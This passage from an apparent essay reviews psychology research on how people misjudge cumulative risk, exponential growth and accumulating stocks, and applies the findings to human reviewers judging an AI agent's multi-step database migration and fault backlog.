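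*Narrative visualizations*, a study of how to communicate cumulative risk, notes that the average underestimate may come from some people who guess far too low and others who guess slightly too high. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, about 4,800 people guessed the risk of exposure to the virus at events of different sizes. Their guesses were only 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but many individuals were far off in one direction or the other. A company could therefore get a reasonable estimate by averaging its reviewers' guesses, even if nearly all of them were wrong. It would lose that benefit if a single reviewer approved each plan.

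Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005) argue in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk* that people's estimates depend partly on their motives, as well as on their methods of calculation. If so, an overseer who badly wants the migration finished may be especially likely to underestimate the risk.

### Why this differs from the Linda problem

The best-known mistake about conjunctions is a different one, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman who sounds like a stereotypical feminist, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and a feminist. Almost 90% chose the second option, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. That option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

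The conjunction fallacy is an error in the order of two probabilities, whereas Bar-Hillel's participants overestimated a single probability. A person can make either mistake without the other. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that each step of the migration is 99% reliable but gives the whole migration a 90% chance of success. That estimate is 23 percentage points too high, but the reviewer has not committed the conjunction fallacy, because 90% is lower than 99%. Another reviewer might give the date conversion a 60% chance of working, and the date and currency conversions a 70% chance of both working. This reviewer has committed the conjunction fallacy, but if each conversion is really 99% reliable, both work 98% of the time, so 70% is an underestimate.

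Both mistakes may come from averaging the probabilities of the two events. The average of a high and a low probability is always higher than the low one, so people who average will commit the fallacy and overestimate the conjunction. Juslin and colleagues cite evidence that the fallacy is just as common when there is no stereotype for the answer to match. This suggests that how people combine probabilities matters at least as much as Linda's description.

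Even so, a remedy that reduces overestimation may not reduce the conjunction fallacy. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues let some students see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for students who had to rely on memory. The conjunction fallacy fell from 58% of answers to 41%, but that difference could have been due to chance. The marble and production-line experiments are therefore better evidence than the Linda problem about whether a reviewer will overestimate a plan's chance of success.

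### What improves the estimates

McCloy and colleagues found that people do much better when they consider only those who remain after each step. In one problem, 30% of the people in a village catch an eye infection each year. All 37 participants started with 1,000 villagers and worked through three years, one at a time. Each year, some were asked how many of the original 1,000 had so far escaped infection, while others were asked only about the villagers who were still healthy. Of the 1,000 villagers, 700 escape in the first year, 490 of those escape in the second, and 343 of those escape in the third.

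Participants who followed the healthy villagers got 22 of 24 numbers right on average, compared with 15.4 for the others. The questions seem to have prevented two common mistakes: subtracting 300 people every year and keeping the answer at 700.

A popular alternative is to replace percentages with frequencies, such as "30 out of every 100 people". Earlier research found that this helps with other probability problems, such as interpreting a medical test. In this experiment, it made no reliable difference. Participants who read frequencies got 18.3 numbers right, and those who read percentages got 19.3. But everyone answered in numbers of people, so the experiment tested only the wording of the information they received.

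A reviewer could use the same method for the migration, but grouping the steps is easier than following the survivors through all 40 by hand. If each step has a 1% failure rate, ten steps stop roughly 10% of the migrations that reach them. Of 1,000 migrations, about 900 get through the first 10 steps, 810 through 20, 729 through 30 and 656 through all 40 (the exact answer is 669).

Training also helps. Juslin and colleagues had students make 60 practice estimates and told them the correct answer after each one. Their typical error fell from 23 percentage points to 9. These figures include a version about blood samples that used the same arithmetic. After practice, some of the students who judged the chance of an error-free bottle seemed to multiply the probabilities. Those who judged the chance of at least one error seemed to add up the risks and scale down the total. This worked about as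 well as multiplying, because adding is accurate when the total risk is small.

Overseers rarely get such good feedback. When a migration finishes, they learn whether it worked, not whether its chance of working was 67% or 99%. A reviewer who believed the chance was 99% would have to see quite a few migrations before the failures made it clear that this was too high.

The best results came from changing the scale. Juslin and colleagues converted each failure probability p to a risk score of −100 × log₂(1 − p). Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the score for the whole production line is the sum of the scores for its steps. Every 100 points halves the chance of success. After practice, students using these scores were almost perfectly accurate, while those using ordinary probabilities still made systematic errors. Only 12 students received the new scale, but the difference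 was large.

On this scale, a step that fails 1% of the time scores 1.45 points. Forty such steps score 58, which corresponds to the migration's 67% chance of success. A reviewer could compare two plans by adding up each plan's points, without calculating any powers.

Listing the risks without combining them could lead people to underestimate the overall risk. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor in which people learned the overall chance of something bad and also the smaller chances of the separate ways it could happen. For example, people might read that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection, and that one kind of flea accounts for 10%, another for 8%, and so on. The extra detail made the infection seem less likely. Adding "1% risk" beside each of a plan's 40 steps might therefore make the plan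 seem safer to a reviewer, even if "33% risk" still appeared at the top.

### A reviewer's estimate for the migration

A reviewer who anchors on the typical step of the 40-step migration would start from 99% and perhaps lower the estimate to about 95%, but the chance that all 40 steps succeed is 67%.

The error depends heavily on the reviewer's method and the length of the plan. This table gives the chance of at least one failure when each step is 99% reliable:

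| Reviewer's method | 10 steps | 40 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the risk of one step, or averages | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Adds the risks | 10% | 40% | 120% |
| Multiplies the reliabilities (correct) | 10% | 33% | 70% |

Reviewers who add the steps' error rates slightly overestimate the migration's chance of failure, and they will know that something is wrong if a total reaches 120%. Reviewers who average the rates get 1%, which looks plausible for a plan of any length, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

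It is harder to say how many reviewers would average and how far they would adjust. In most of these experiments, people combined two to seven events, often with individual risks of 10% or more, and nobody judged forty steps that each had a 99% chance of success. Reviewers who have seen long projects fail might adjust more for forty steps than for seven. But they would have to adjust much further to reach the right answer, and the risk of each step is small enough that they might dismiss it.

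The experiments also usually gave people the probability of each event or let them learn it. An agent's plan rarely comes with these probabilities, so the reviewer has to guess how reliable the steps are. An error in that guess can partly cancel out the error in combining the steps. Ela (2017), in a study of young adults, notes that they tend to overestimate the risk of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and underestimate the risk from having it repeatedly. Similarly, a reviewer who distrusts the agent and thinks each step is only 90% reliable might average the steps and give the migration a 90% chance, which is closer to the truth than 99%.

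Reviewers also overestimate the chance of success by less when the agent repairs its mistakes. If the agent fixes 80% of them in time, a reviewer who gives the plan a 99% chance of success is only seven percentage points too high. Anchoring on the typical step's success rate is therefore most dangerous in plans with many steps that the agent cannot check or undo.

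## Judging damage that multiplies

A reviewer who gives the 40-step migration a 99% chance of success is 32 percentage points too optimistic. A reviewer who misjudges damage that multiplies can be wrong by far more. With the duplicated customer table, ten joins would produce 1,024 copies of each order, but a reviewer who expects each join to add one more copy would predict 11.

People tend to judge exponential growth as closer to linear than it is, a mistake called exponential growth bias. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in savings, pollution and epidemics. A quantity that grows linearly rises by the same amount at every step, while one that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage, so each rise is bigger than the last.

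### A formula for the bias

Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single number, α, which measures how accurately a person perceives compounding. If a quantity starts at P and grows at rate i for T periods, its final value is P(1 + i)ᵀ, but the person perceives it as P[(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α)iT]. When α is 1, the second term disappears and the person is right. When α is 0, the person perceives linear growth, P(1 + iT). In between, people behave as if a savings account reinvested only part of the interest.

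Suppose the old database contains 100 wrong product records. The agent creates new records by copying details from existing ones, so the number of wrong records grows by 15% at each of the 40 steps. After the last step, there are 100 × 1.15⁴⁰, or about 26,800, wrong records. A reviewer with an α of 0 expects 15 more at each step and predicts 700. The median α in Levy and Tasoff's survey of Americans was 0.53. A reviewer with that score would predict about 2,400, less than a tenth of the actual number.

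The bias is hard to notice early on. After five steps, the linear reviewer expects 175 wrong records and the actual number is 201, so the forecast looks decent.

Someone who watches the run can update the forecast, but the new forecast will also be too low. At step 20, the linear reviewer would see about 1,640 wrong records and predict 6,500 by step 40. At step 30, the reviewer would see 6,600 and raise the prediction to 16,600. Levy and Tasoff show that the same bias would lead people with debts to find repeatedly that they owe more than they expected and to cut their spending plans. In their laboratory test, some participants saw an updated balance after every decision, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone learned from it.

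People may underestimate compounding even more than linear thinking would suggest. In an older formula by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), people perceive growth as exponential but with too small an exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar restate the formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. Leaving aside a constant that is usually close to 1, people perceive growth of eᵇ per step as eᵝᵇ. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. At 0.20, growth of 15% a step would be perceived as 2.8%, and the reviewer would expect about 300 wrong records after 40 steps, fewer than the linear guess.

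Levy and Tasoff object that this formula implies an error after a single period, before anything has compounded. It also extrapolates poorly to 40 steps, because even a constant slightly above 1 makes a large difference over that many steps.

### How far people underestimate

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. In an example of the difficulty from Timmers and Wagenaar, an index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years reaches 22,026 five years later. The title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) suggests that seeing more of the series doesn't help.

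Guessing low could be sensible in these experiments, since most exponential growth eventually slows. That reason doesn't apply to compound interest, which follows a fixed rule, yet most participants in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

Levy and Tasoff's survey is probably the best evidence of how common the bias is. They used a representative sample of the US population, paid people for accurate answers, and let them use calculators or ask friends. About a third of participants had an α of 0, and 96% were below 1.

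The bias also seems to matter outside experiments. Levy and Tasoff describe a study of household finance by Stango and Zinman, who used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 and measured the bias with a single survey question. More biased people had more short-term debt relative to their income, kept less of their wealth in shares, and had a lower net worth. In Levy and Tasoff's own data, full accuracy was associated with 62% more savings than full bias, after controlling for income, education and age. Neither result proves that the bias makes people poorer, because people with savings also have more reason to learn how interest works.

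People can underestimate growth even when they have just lived through it. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants remembered a flatter curve than the real one. Overall, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. An overseer who reads a log and remembers roughly how many faults there were at each stage could likewise underestimate how fast the faults multiplied.

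Conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's early statements playing down the virus. If people's attitudes affect how they see growth, an overseer who trusts an agent might also underestimate how its errors compound.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Mathematical training helps less than one might expect. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and education or age. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023), 95 students of computer science or foreign languages answered questions about graphs of an epidemic. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly before a short lesson, although the computer scientists were more confident.

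That study was small, with roughly 24 students from each subject per type of graph. On an ordinary graph where the right forecast was 640 cases, the computer science students' average was 414 and the language students' was 282, so the researchers may have missed a real difference. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also note that in a larger study with 521 participants, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), people with more mathematical knowledge tended to underestimate less. A reviewer with a technical degree is therefore probably somewhat better at judging this kind of growth, but still likely to guess too low.

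Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it either. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a hypothetical epidemic. Some read that a country had 974 cases, growing by 26% a day, and estimated the number after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but 90% of this group guessed too low, and their median guess was 15,000. Linear growth would give about 8,600.

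The researchers then asked how most other participants had answered, and 83% of the same group said the others had guessed too low. They were right, but most of them had guessed too low themselves. The question came after the estimates, so it may have prompted some students to think about the bias for the first time. Still, this was the last week of March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth.

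People also seem to underestimate how much their own errors cost. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff offered to sell participants the correct answers to questions about compound growth. Mistakes cost the participants $13.94 on average, but they were willing to pay only $5.76 to avoid them. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) likewise found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people strongly overestimated their own accuracy. They point out that a calculator can fix arithmetic mistakes but not a misunderstanding of how the growth works. A reviewer who expects 700 wrong records has no obvious reason to check that number with a spreadsheet or a colleague.

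### Asking a different question

The most effective remedies express the growth rate differently or change what people have to estimate. Schonger and Sele gave some students the doubling time (three days) instead of the daily growth rate (26%). They also asked some students how long it would take to reach a million cases, instead of how many cases there would be after 30 days.

Other questions concerned measures, such as social distancing, that would slow the spread to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days. The table shows the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it:

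| Question | Correct answer | Students told the growth rate | Students told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 15,000 (90% underestimated) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Giving students doubling times made their median estimate of cases 17 times higher, though it was still only a quarter of the true number. Asking for a time instead of a number of cases helped more, and with both changes the median student answered both questions about time correctly. One of the correct answers, 30 days, is also a natural guess for someone who has no idea, but nobody would arrive at the other, a gain of 50 days, that way. Many individual students were still wrong, so a company that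 relies on one reviewer shouldn't expect the accuracy of the median.

For the migration, the reviewer can estimate the doubling time with the rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021). Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of steps per doubling. At 15% a step, that is 4.8, or about five, so 40 steps contain about eight doublings. Doubling 100 eight times gives 25,600, close to the exact figure of about 26,800.

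The students' worst answers in the table were about how much slowing the spread would help, and they were worse than the students' other mistakes would suggest. Among students who were asked this question first, 66% of those told the growth rate and 76% of those told the doubling time gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two case estimates. This matters for oversight because reviewers often have to decide whether an extra check is worth the delay. A check that halved the spread of wrong records from 15% to 7.5% a step would cut the final number from 26,800 to about 1,800. A reviewer who assumed linear growth would expect a drop from 700 to 400 and might decide to skip the check.

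The reviewer could instead ask when the agent will damage more records than the company's staff can correct by hand. If that limit is 1,000 records, the agent passes it at step 17 with a rate of 15% and at step 32 with a rate of 7.5%, so the check gives the company 15 more steps to notice the problem.

People also do better if they work through the growth in stages. Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of US coronavirus cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Another group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher than the first group's. Each stage covered exactly one doubling, which made the arithmetic easy. A reviewer could get the same advantage in the migration by estimating the number of wrong records every five steps.

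In a separate experiment, a three-sentence warning about the bias also partly corrected people's understanding of recent growth. The warning included the doubling time, which may account for much of the improvement. Lammers and colleagues note that instructions did little in earlier research, and suggest that people were more receptive here because the virus threatened them personally. An overseer may not feel threatened by errors in product records, and so may be less receptive to a warning.

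Timmers and Wagenaar tested inverted series, which fall instead of rise. A growing population, for example, can be presented as a shrinking area of land per person. When 35 students extended falling series or predicted when they would reach a given level, they did much better than people had done with rising ones. For those who predicted values, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for rising series. About a quarter of the students were as accurate as is mathematically possible. A progress report for the migration could therefore give the error rate as one record in 10,000, then one in 5,000, then one in 2,500.

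Most of this evidence comes from a few separate experiments, many about one epidemic. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) announced a systematic review of what reduces the bias and how it affects people's responses to disease. The team had found about a dozen eligible studies and expected to submit the review in June 2023, but no finished version seems to have appeared.

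### Ordinary and logarithmic graphs

Ordinary graphs do little to help people judge compound growth. When Levy and Tasoff showed participants a curve of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, the participants' answers did not improve.

Graphs with a logarithmic axis work better for forecasts. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap between 100 and 1,000 is the same size as that between 1,000 and 10,000. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines precisely and with little bias.

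In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of hypothetical epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, the estimates were about right with a logarithmic axis but too low with a linear one. At the faster growth rates, estimates from the linear graph were clearly worse mainly when its axis ran up to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. A dashboard that shows several agents on one linear graph could create the same problem, since the agent with the most faults would set the scale for all of them.

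Many people can't read logarithmic graphs. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students for the number of cases at a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. The answer is about 300, but many said 500. Only 42% of the students answered correctly, compared with 86% of those who saw the same data on an ordinary graph. But when students had to predict which of two countries a third would resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic graph and 60% with the ordinary one. When forecasting a number, students tended to guess too low from the ordinary graph and too high from the logarithmic one.

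A two-slide lesson reduced the errors on both graphs. The computer scientists gained more. Their average forecast on the ordinary graph rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406. Both groups answered the same questions about the same data immediately after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit would last. An overseer who needs both the current number of faults and a forecast would do best with a logarithmic graph that has the latest count printed beside it.

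### Which agent errors multiply

In nearly all these experiments, people knew that something was growing, and they either knew the rate or could see the series. A reviewer who reads "join orders to customers" in a plan sees neither a rate nor a series, and has to recognise that an error will multiply before any of the remedies can help.

Errors multiply when existing errors produce new ones, so more errors at one step lead to more new errors at the next. This happens when an agent copies faulty records and then copies the copies, and it can happen with code too. Suppose an agent writes a sales report with a faulty date calculation and copies it for each of five regions. It then copies each regional report for four product lines, and copies each of those for three currencies, producing 60 faulty reports in the last step.

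If the agent instead adds one copy of the original report at each step, the number of faulty reports grows linearly. If all 60 reports call one shared date function, a mistake in that function still affects every report, but it only has to be fixed once.

When agents build on one another's output, a false claim multiplies only if agents pass their work to more than one other agent. If each agent passes its work to two others, the claim can reach two agents, then four, then eight.

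Repairs can also stop the multiplication, and small differences in the repair rate can greatly change the outcome. Suppose an agent starts with 100 wrong records, and at each step their number grows by 15% before the agent fixes some of them. Fixing 10% per step leaves about 400 wrong records after 40 steps, while fixing 15% leaves about 40. The reviewer mainly needs to know whether the agent fixes wrong records faster than it copies them.

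Even unrepaired errors stop multiplying once there is nothing left to corrupt. Schonger and Sele note that most real exponential growth has a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, may describe the long run better. If the database had room for only 10,000 product records, the number of wrong ones could not reach 26,800. On a logistic curve with the same initial growth, about 7,300 would be wrong after 40 steps, which is still far more than the linear guess of 700.

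The bias would make people underestimate the chance that every step succeeds, so it should not be used to explain why people in the experiments on chains of events usually overestimated it. That chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and a person who thinks linearly expects it to shrink faster than it does. Levy and Tasoff give the example of an asset that loses 10% of its value each year. After five years it is worth 59% of its original price, but a fully biased person expects 50%. By the same reasoning, a fully biased reviewer would give the migration a 60% chance of success instead of the correct 67%.

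The bias also does not apply to the migration's file of exceptions, which grows linearly, by the same ten records at every copying step.

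## Judging problems that accumulate

A reviewer can forecast the size of the migration's file of exceptions with addition and subtraction, because the exceptions don't compound. Many people still get problems of this kind wrong, including graduate students who have taken calculus.

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the records in the file or the water in a bathtub. An inflow fills it and an outflow drains it. If S(t) is the stock at time t, then

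S(t) = S(0) + the sum of (inflow − outflow) over every period up to t.

Net flow is inflow minus outflow. The file starts empty and has a net flow of ten records per step, so it holds 300 after 30 steps. A stock rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking. If you turn a tap down halfway, the bath still fills as long as water comes in faster than it drains.

Psychologists use the term stock-flow failure for the failure to infer how a stock changes from its inflow and outflow.

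### People in a department store

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph with separate lines for the number of people entering and leaving a department store in each of 30 minutes. The students had about ten minutes to say when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

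The two questions about the stock can be answered without calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when the lines cross, and after that more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13 and emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it, so the store loses more people after minute 13 than it gained before, and it is emptiest at minute 30.

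Nearly all the students could read the graph, with 96% knowing when the most people entered and 95% knowing when the most people left. But only 44% knew when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the gap between the lines was widest. About 29% said the store was fullest at minute 8, when the crowd was growing fastest, and 30% said it was emptiest at minute 17, when the crowd was shrinking fastest. Another 17% said the graph didn't show when the store was fullest, and 25% said it didn't show when the store was emptiest.

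A reviewer who made the same mistake with an agent's log would think the number of unrepaired faults peaked when it was growing fastest. The number actually peaks later, when faults are repaired as fast as new ones appear.

### Attempts to make the problem easier

Perhaps the graph simply contained too much information. Cronin and colleagues cut the data to 12 minutes and gave it to 271 students on a later run of the course, each of whom saw it in one of four formats. This table shows how many answered each question about the stock correctly:

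| Format | When was the store fullest? | When was it emptiest? |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers | 54% | 45% |
| Sentences | 47% | 42% |

Students who saw the shorter line graph did not do significantly better than those who saw the original. The advantage of bars over lines could also have been due to chance.

A more familiar setting didn't help either. The researchers relabelled the original graph to show water entering and leaving a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars, with the distance between them as the stock. Among 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, 28% knew when the stock was highest and 26% knew when it was lowest. Results did not differ reliably between the versions. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but only three of the 13 students who saw the bathtub version knew when the tub was fullest.

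To test whether people were just careless, the researchers told 32 students at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all four answers were right, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16% and 13% got the two questions about the stock right, no better than students without this incentive. The students then learned which answers were wrong and could try again as often as they liked. By the end of the hour, 81% and 84% had the right answers, but they had needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both. Many didn't believe that their first answers were wrong. An overseer who misjudges a backlog is unlikely to be told so promptly or to get a second try at the same problem.

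The most discouraging result came from an even simpler task. The store started empty, ten people entered and five left every minute, and 37 students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net number of people entering each minute. Anyone who made this mistake with the migration would expect the exceptions file to end up with ten records instead of 300.

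The exercise did seem to help some students with the next problem, which asked the usual four questions about a five-minute graph. Of the 19 who had done the exercise correctly, 53% knew when the store was fullest and 68% knew when it was emptiest. Of the 18 who had done it wrong, none knew when the store was fullest and only one knew when it was emptiest.

### Expecting the stock to look like its flows

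People who can't work out a stock often assume it follows the same pattern over time as its flows, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. For example, the US national debt is a stock and the government's deficit is its net inflow, so the debt keeps rising until the deficit reaches zero. Someone using the heuristic would expect the debt to fall whenever the government cuts the deficit.

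To test this directly, the researchers gave 282 MIT students one of eight graphs of people entering and leaving the store and asked them to draw how the number of people inside changed. Students only had to get the general shape right, but 54% did. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

When both flows were constant, 83% of the students drew the stock correctly, but only 19% did when the outflow was constant and the inflow rose in an S-shaped curve. The first result suggests that many technically trained reviewers could forecast the size of the file of exceptions.

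In one of the graphs, the number of people entering the store fell each minute but stayed above the number leaving until the last minute. The store therefore kept filling, but more and more slowly. About 44% of the students who saw this graph drew the number of people in the store incorrectly. About one student in seven, a third of those who got it wrong, drew the number falling. Nearly half of those who got it wrong drew it rising in a straight line, so they knew that the store was filling but missed that the filling was slowing down.

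The heuristic can also cause needless alarm. In another graph, arrivals increased but never exceeded departures, so the store emptied. Of the 42% who got this wrong, almost half drew a line that rose along with the arrivals. Similarly, a reviewer might worry about a rise in new faults even though the agent is repairing faults faster than they appear.

The heuristic works in one case, when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock eventually grows at the same rate. If the total number of wrong product records grows by 15% a step, the number added at each step also grows by 15%, so the two curves have the same shape. A reviewer who has learned from such errors that the total and the additions always move together will be wrong about backlogs.

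### Expertise and teaching

An earlier study found similar results with different graphs. In *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. The flows followed simple patterns, but according to Cronin and colleagues, fewer than half of the students sketched the amount correctly.

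Sterman and Booth Sweeney later reversed the task by showing people the stock and asking for the flows. In *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007), they gave 212 MIT graduate students a scenario in which atmospheric carbon dioxide rises slowly and levels off by 2100, and asked them to draw the emissions that would produce it. The students knew that emissions were about double what natural processes removed, so emissions had to fall until they equalled removal. But 84% drew flows inconsistent with the scenario, and nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal.

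Both tests used students with strong general training. People who manage stocks at work might do better. Doctors, for example, balance the fluids that a patient receives and loses. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) compared 180 medical students with 180 students from another university. Each student saw the department store graph with one of six sets of labels, four of which were medical.

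Overall, 29% of the medical students and 13% of the people without medical training identified when the stock was highest, and 23% and 14% identified when it was lowest. The medical students' advantage was largest on the version about the store, where 69% identified the highest point, compared with 27% of the others. But they did no better than the others on the versions about bone tissue, blood glucose and body temperature. Students who had studied medicine for longer did no better than those who had just started.

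The average medical student in the experiment had only a year and a half of training, so experienced doctors might do better. The medical students also answered online, while the others used paper. The glucose version may have confused people who knew the subject, because its flows were the production of two hormones that regulate glucose, not amounts of glucose. Still, only a third of the medical students could tell when the patient's body fluids were highest, a problem close to one they will face at work. A company shouldn't assume that a database engineer will judge a backlog of database faults correctly.

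Teaching people about accumulation works much better. In *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching*, Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) studied an oversubscribed course at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi. A computer randomly chose 45 of the 90 student applicants to attend. The course included 42 hours of teaching over five months, some of it using software for modelling stocks and flows.

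Before the course, both groups did equally badly on the department store problem, with at most 20% right on either question about the stock. The researchers then gave them the eight drawing problems, four halfway through the course and four at the end. The students on the course got 64% right overall, compared with 27% for those who had been turned away. On the problem where the inflow falls but stays above the outflow, 98% of the students on the course were right, compared with 38% of the others.

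Random selection makes this good evidence that the course caused the improvement. How much teaching people need is less clear. Halfway through, the students on the course were only moderately ahead, although the first four problems also differed from the last four. The experiment also did not test whether they would recognise a stock at work, where no one has labelled the inflow and outflow.

### Is the problem the reasoning or the format?

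Some researchers think the graphs cause much of the trouble. A line graph draws attention to peaks and wide gaps, which are the points people wrongly choose. When Cronin and colleagues compared formats, 44% of the wrong answers about when the store was fullest named the widest gap among students who saw the line graph, but only 3% did among those who saw the table. When Korzilius and colleagues asked people to think aloud while solving the department store problem, most concentrated on the peaks and the differences between them.

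In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) tested whether people have trouble seeing the relevant parts of the graph. They made 18 versions that differed in where the lines crossed and in how the areas before and after the crossing compared. Their 957 online participants could tell which area was larger about 98% of the time, but only 18% then knew when the store was fullest, and 13% when it was emptiest. Participants could see the relevant parts of the graph but didn't know that these answered the questions. People who judged the areas more accurately did no better on the questions, and none of the changes to the graph made a reliable difference.

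Other changes do help. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Fischer and Gonzalez in which people made fewer mistakes when the questions drew attention to the overall trend instead of single moments. *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems* reports that pictograms strongly improved performance in an earlier experiment, although later comparisons have not always found an advantage.

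Words may also be easier than graphs. Funke's *How we conceptualize climate change* offers an explanation of why people misunderstand accumulation shown on a graph but understand it better when it is described in words. Cronin and colleagues found that sentences were no better than a line graph, but their sentences only listed 24 numbers, such as how many people entered and left in the third minute. A description could instead state that more people entered than left until the seventh minute, so that readers wouldn't have to make the most important comparison themselves.

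An analogy can have a similar effect. *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning* (Kary, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) combined six studies in which 202 psychology students had to draw the inflow that would stabilize a stock. Some students saw the carbon dioxide problem, and others saw the same problem described in terms of spending, earnings and debt. A third group saw the climate problem with the financial terms in brackets beside the scientific ones.

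Fewer students drew a rising inflow in the debt problem than in the climate problem. Using financial terms only as an analogy also reduced this mistake. The method can't show for certain how any one student reasoned, and a student who drew a falling line didn't necessarily draw the right one. Kary and colleagues add that other analogies for the climate problem, including bathtubs and balloons with two openings, have had mixed success. Debt may work better because people already know that they will owe more if they spend more than they earn, even if they spend less than last month.

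The failure seems to lie mainly in people's reasoning rather than in the format of the data. People who saw tables or sentences made different mistakes from those who saw line graphs, but they were wrong about as often. Nearly half of one group couldn't keep a running total with ten people entering and five leaving. The students in India learned to solve problems in the same graphical format they had failed with before. But a good format can remind people of a principle they already know, or save them from applying it. The simplest remedy is to show an overseer the stock itself.

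### A growing backlog of faults

Suppose the migration is finished and the agent now maintains the new database. In its first week it introduces eight new faults a day. By the fourth week it introduces only five a day, and throughout the month it repairs three a day. If the backlog starts at zero, the figures look like this:

| Week | New faults per day | Repairs per day | Backlog at end of week |
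|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 63 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 84 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 98 |

A chart of new faults would show a 38% drop, but the backlog has almost tripled since the end of the first week. A reviewer who used the correlation heuristic would expect the backlog to have shrunk.

About one MIT student in seven drew this pattern as a falling stock. The share is probably higher among ordinary reviewers, since 62% of the untaught students in India got the same kind of problem wrong in some way, compared with 44% at MIT. Other reviewers would make the opposite mistake. If they assumed the backlog kept growing by 35 faults a week, they would expect 140 after four weeks.

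The agent does introduce fewer new faults over time, and if that trend continued, the backlog would eventually shrink. Suppose the number of new faults per day fell by one each week. The backlog would reach 105 in week 5 and stay there through week 6, when new faults and repairs would both be three a day. The agent would introduce its last fault in week 8, but at three repairs a day it wouldn't clear the backlog until the end of week 12.

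A reviewer judging the situation needs to know the backlog at the start of a period and the number of faults added and repaired during it. The report should also state the current backlog, even though it follows from these numbers, because people fail at working it out. It could also compare the two rates in words, for example, "The agent is still adding faults faster than it repairs them."

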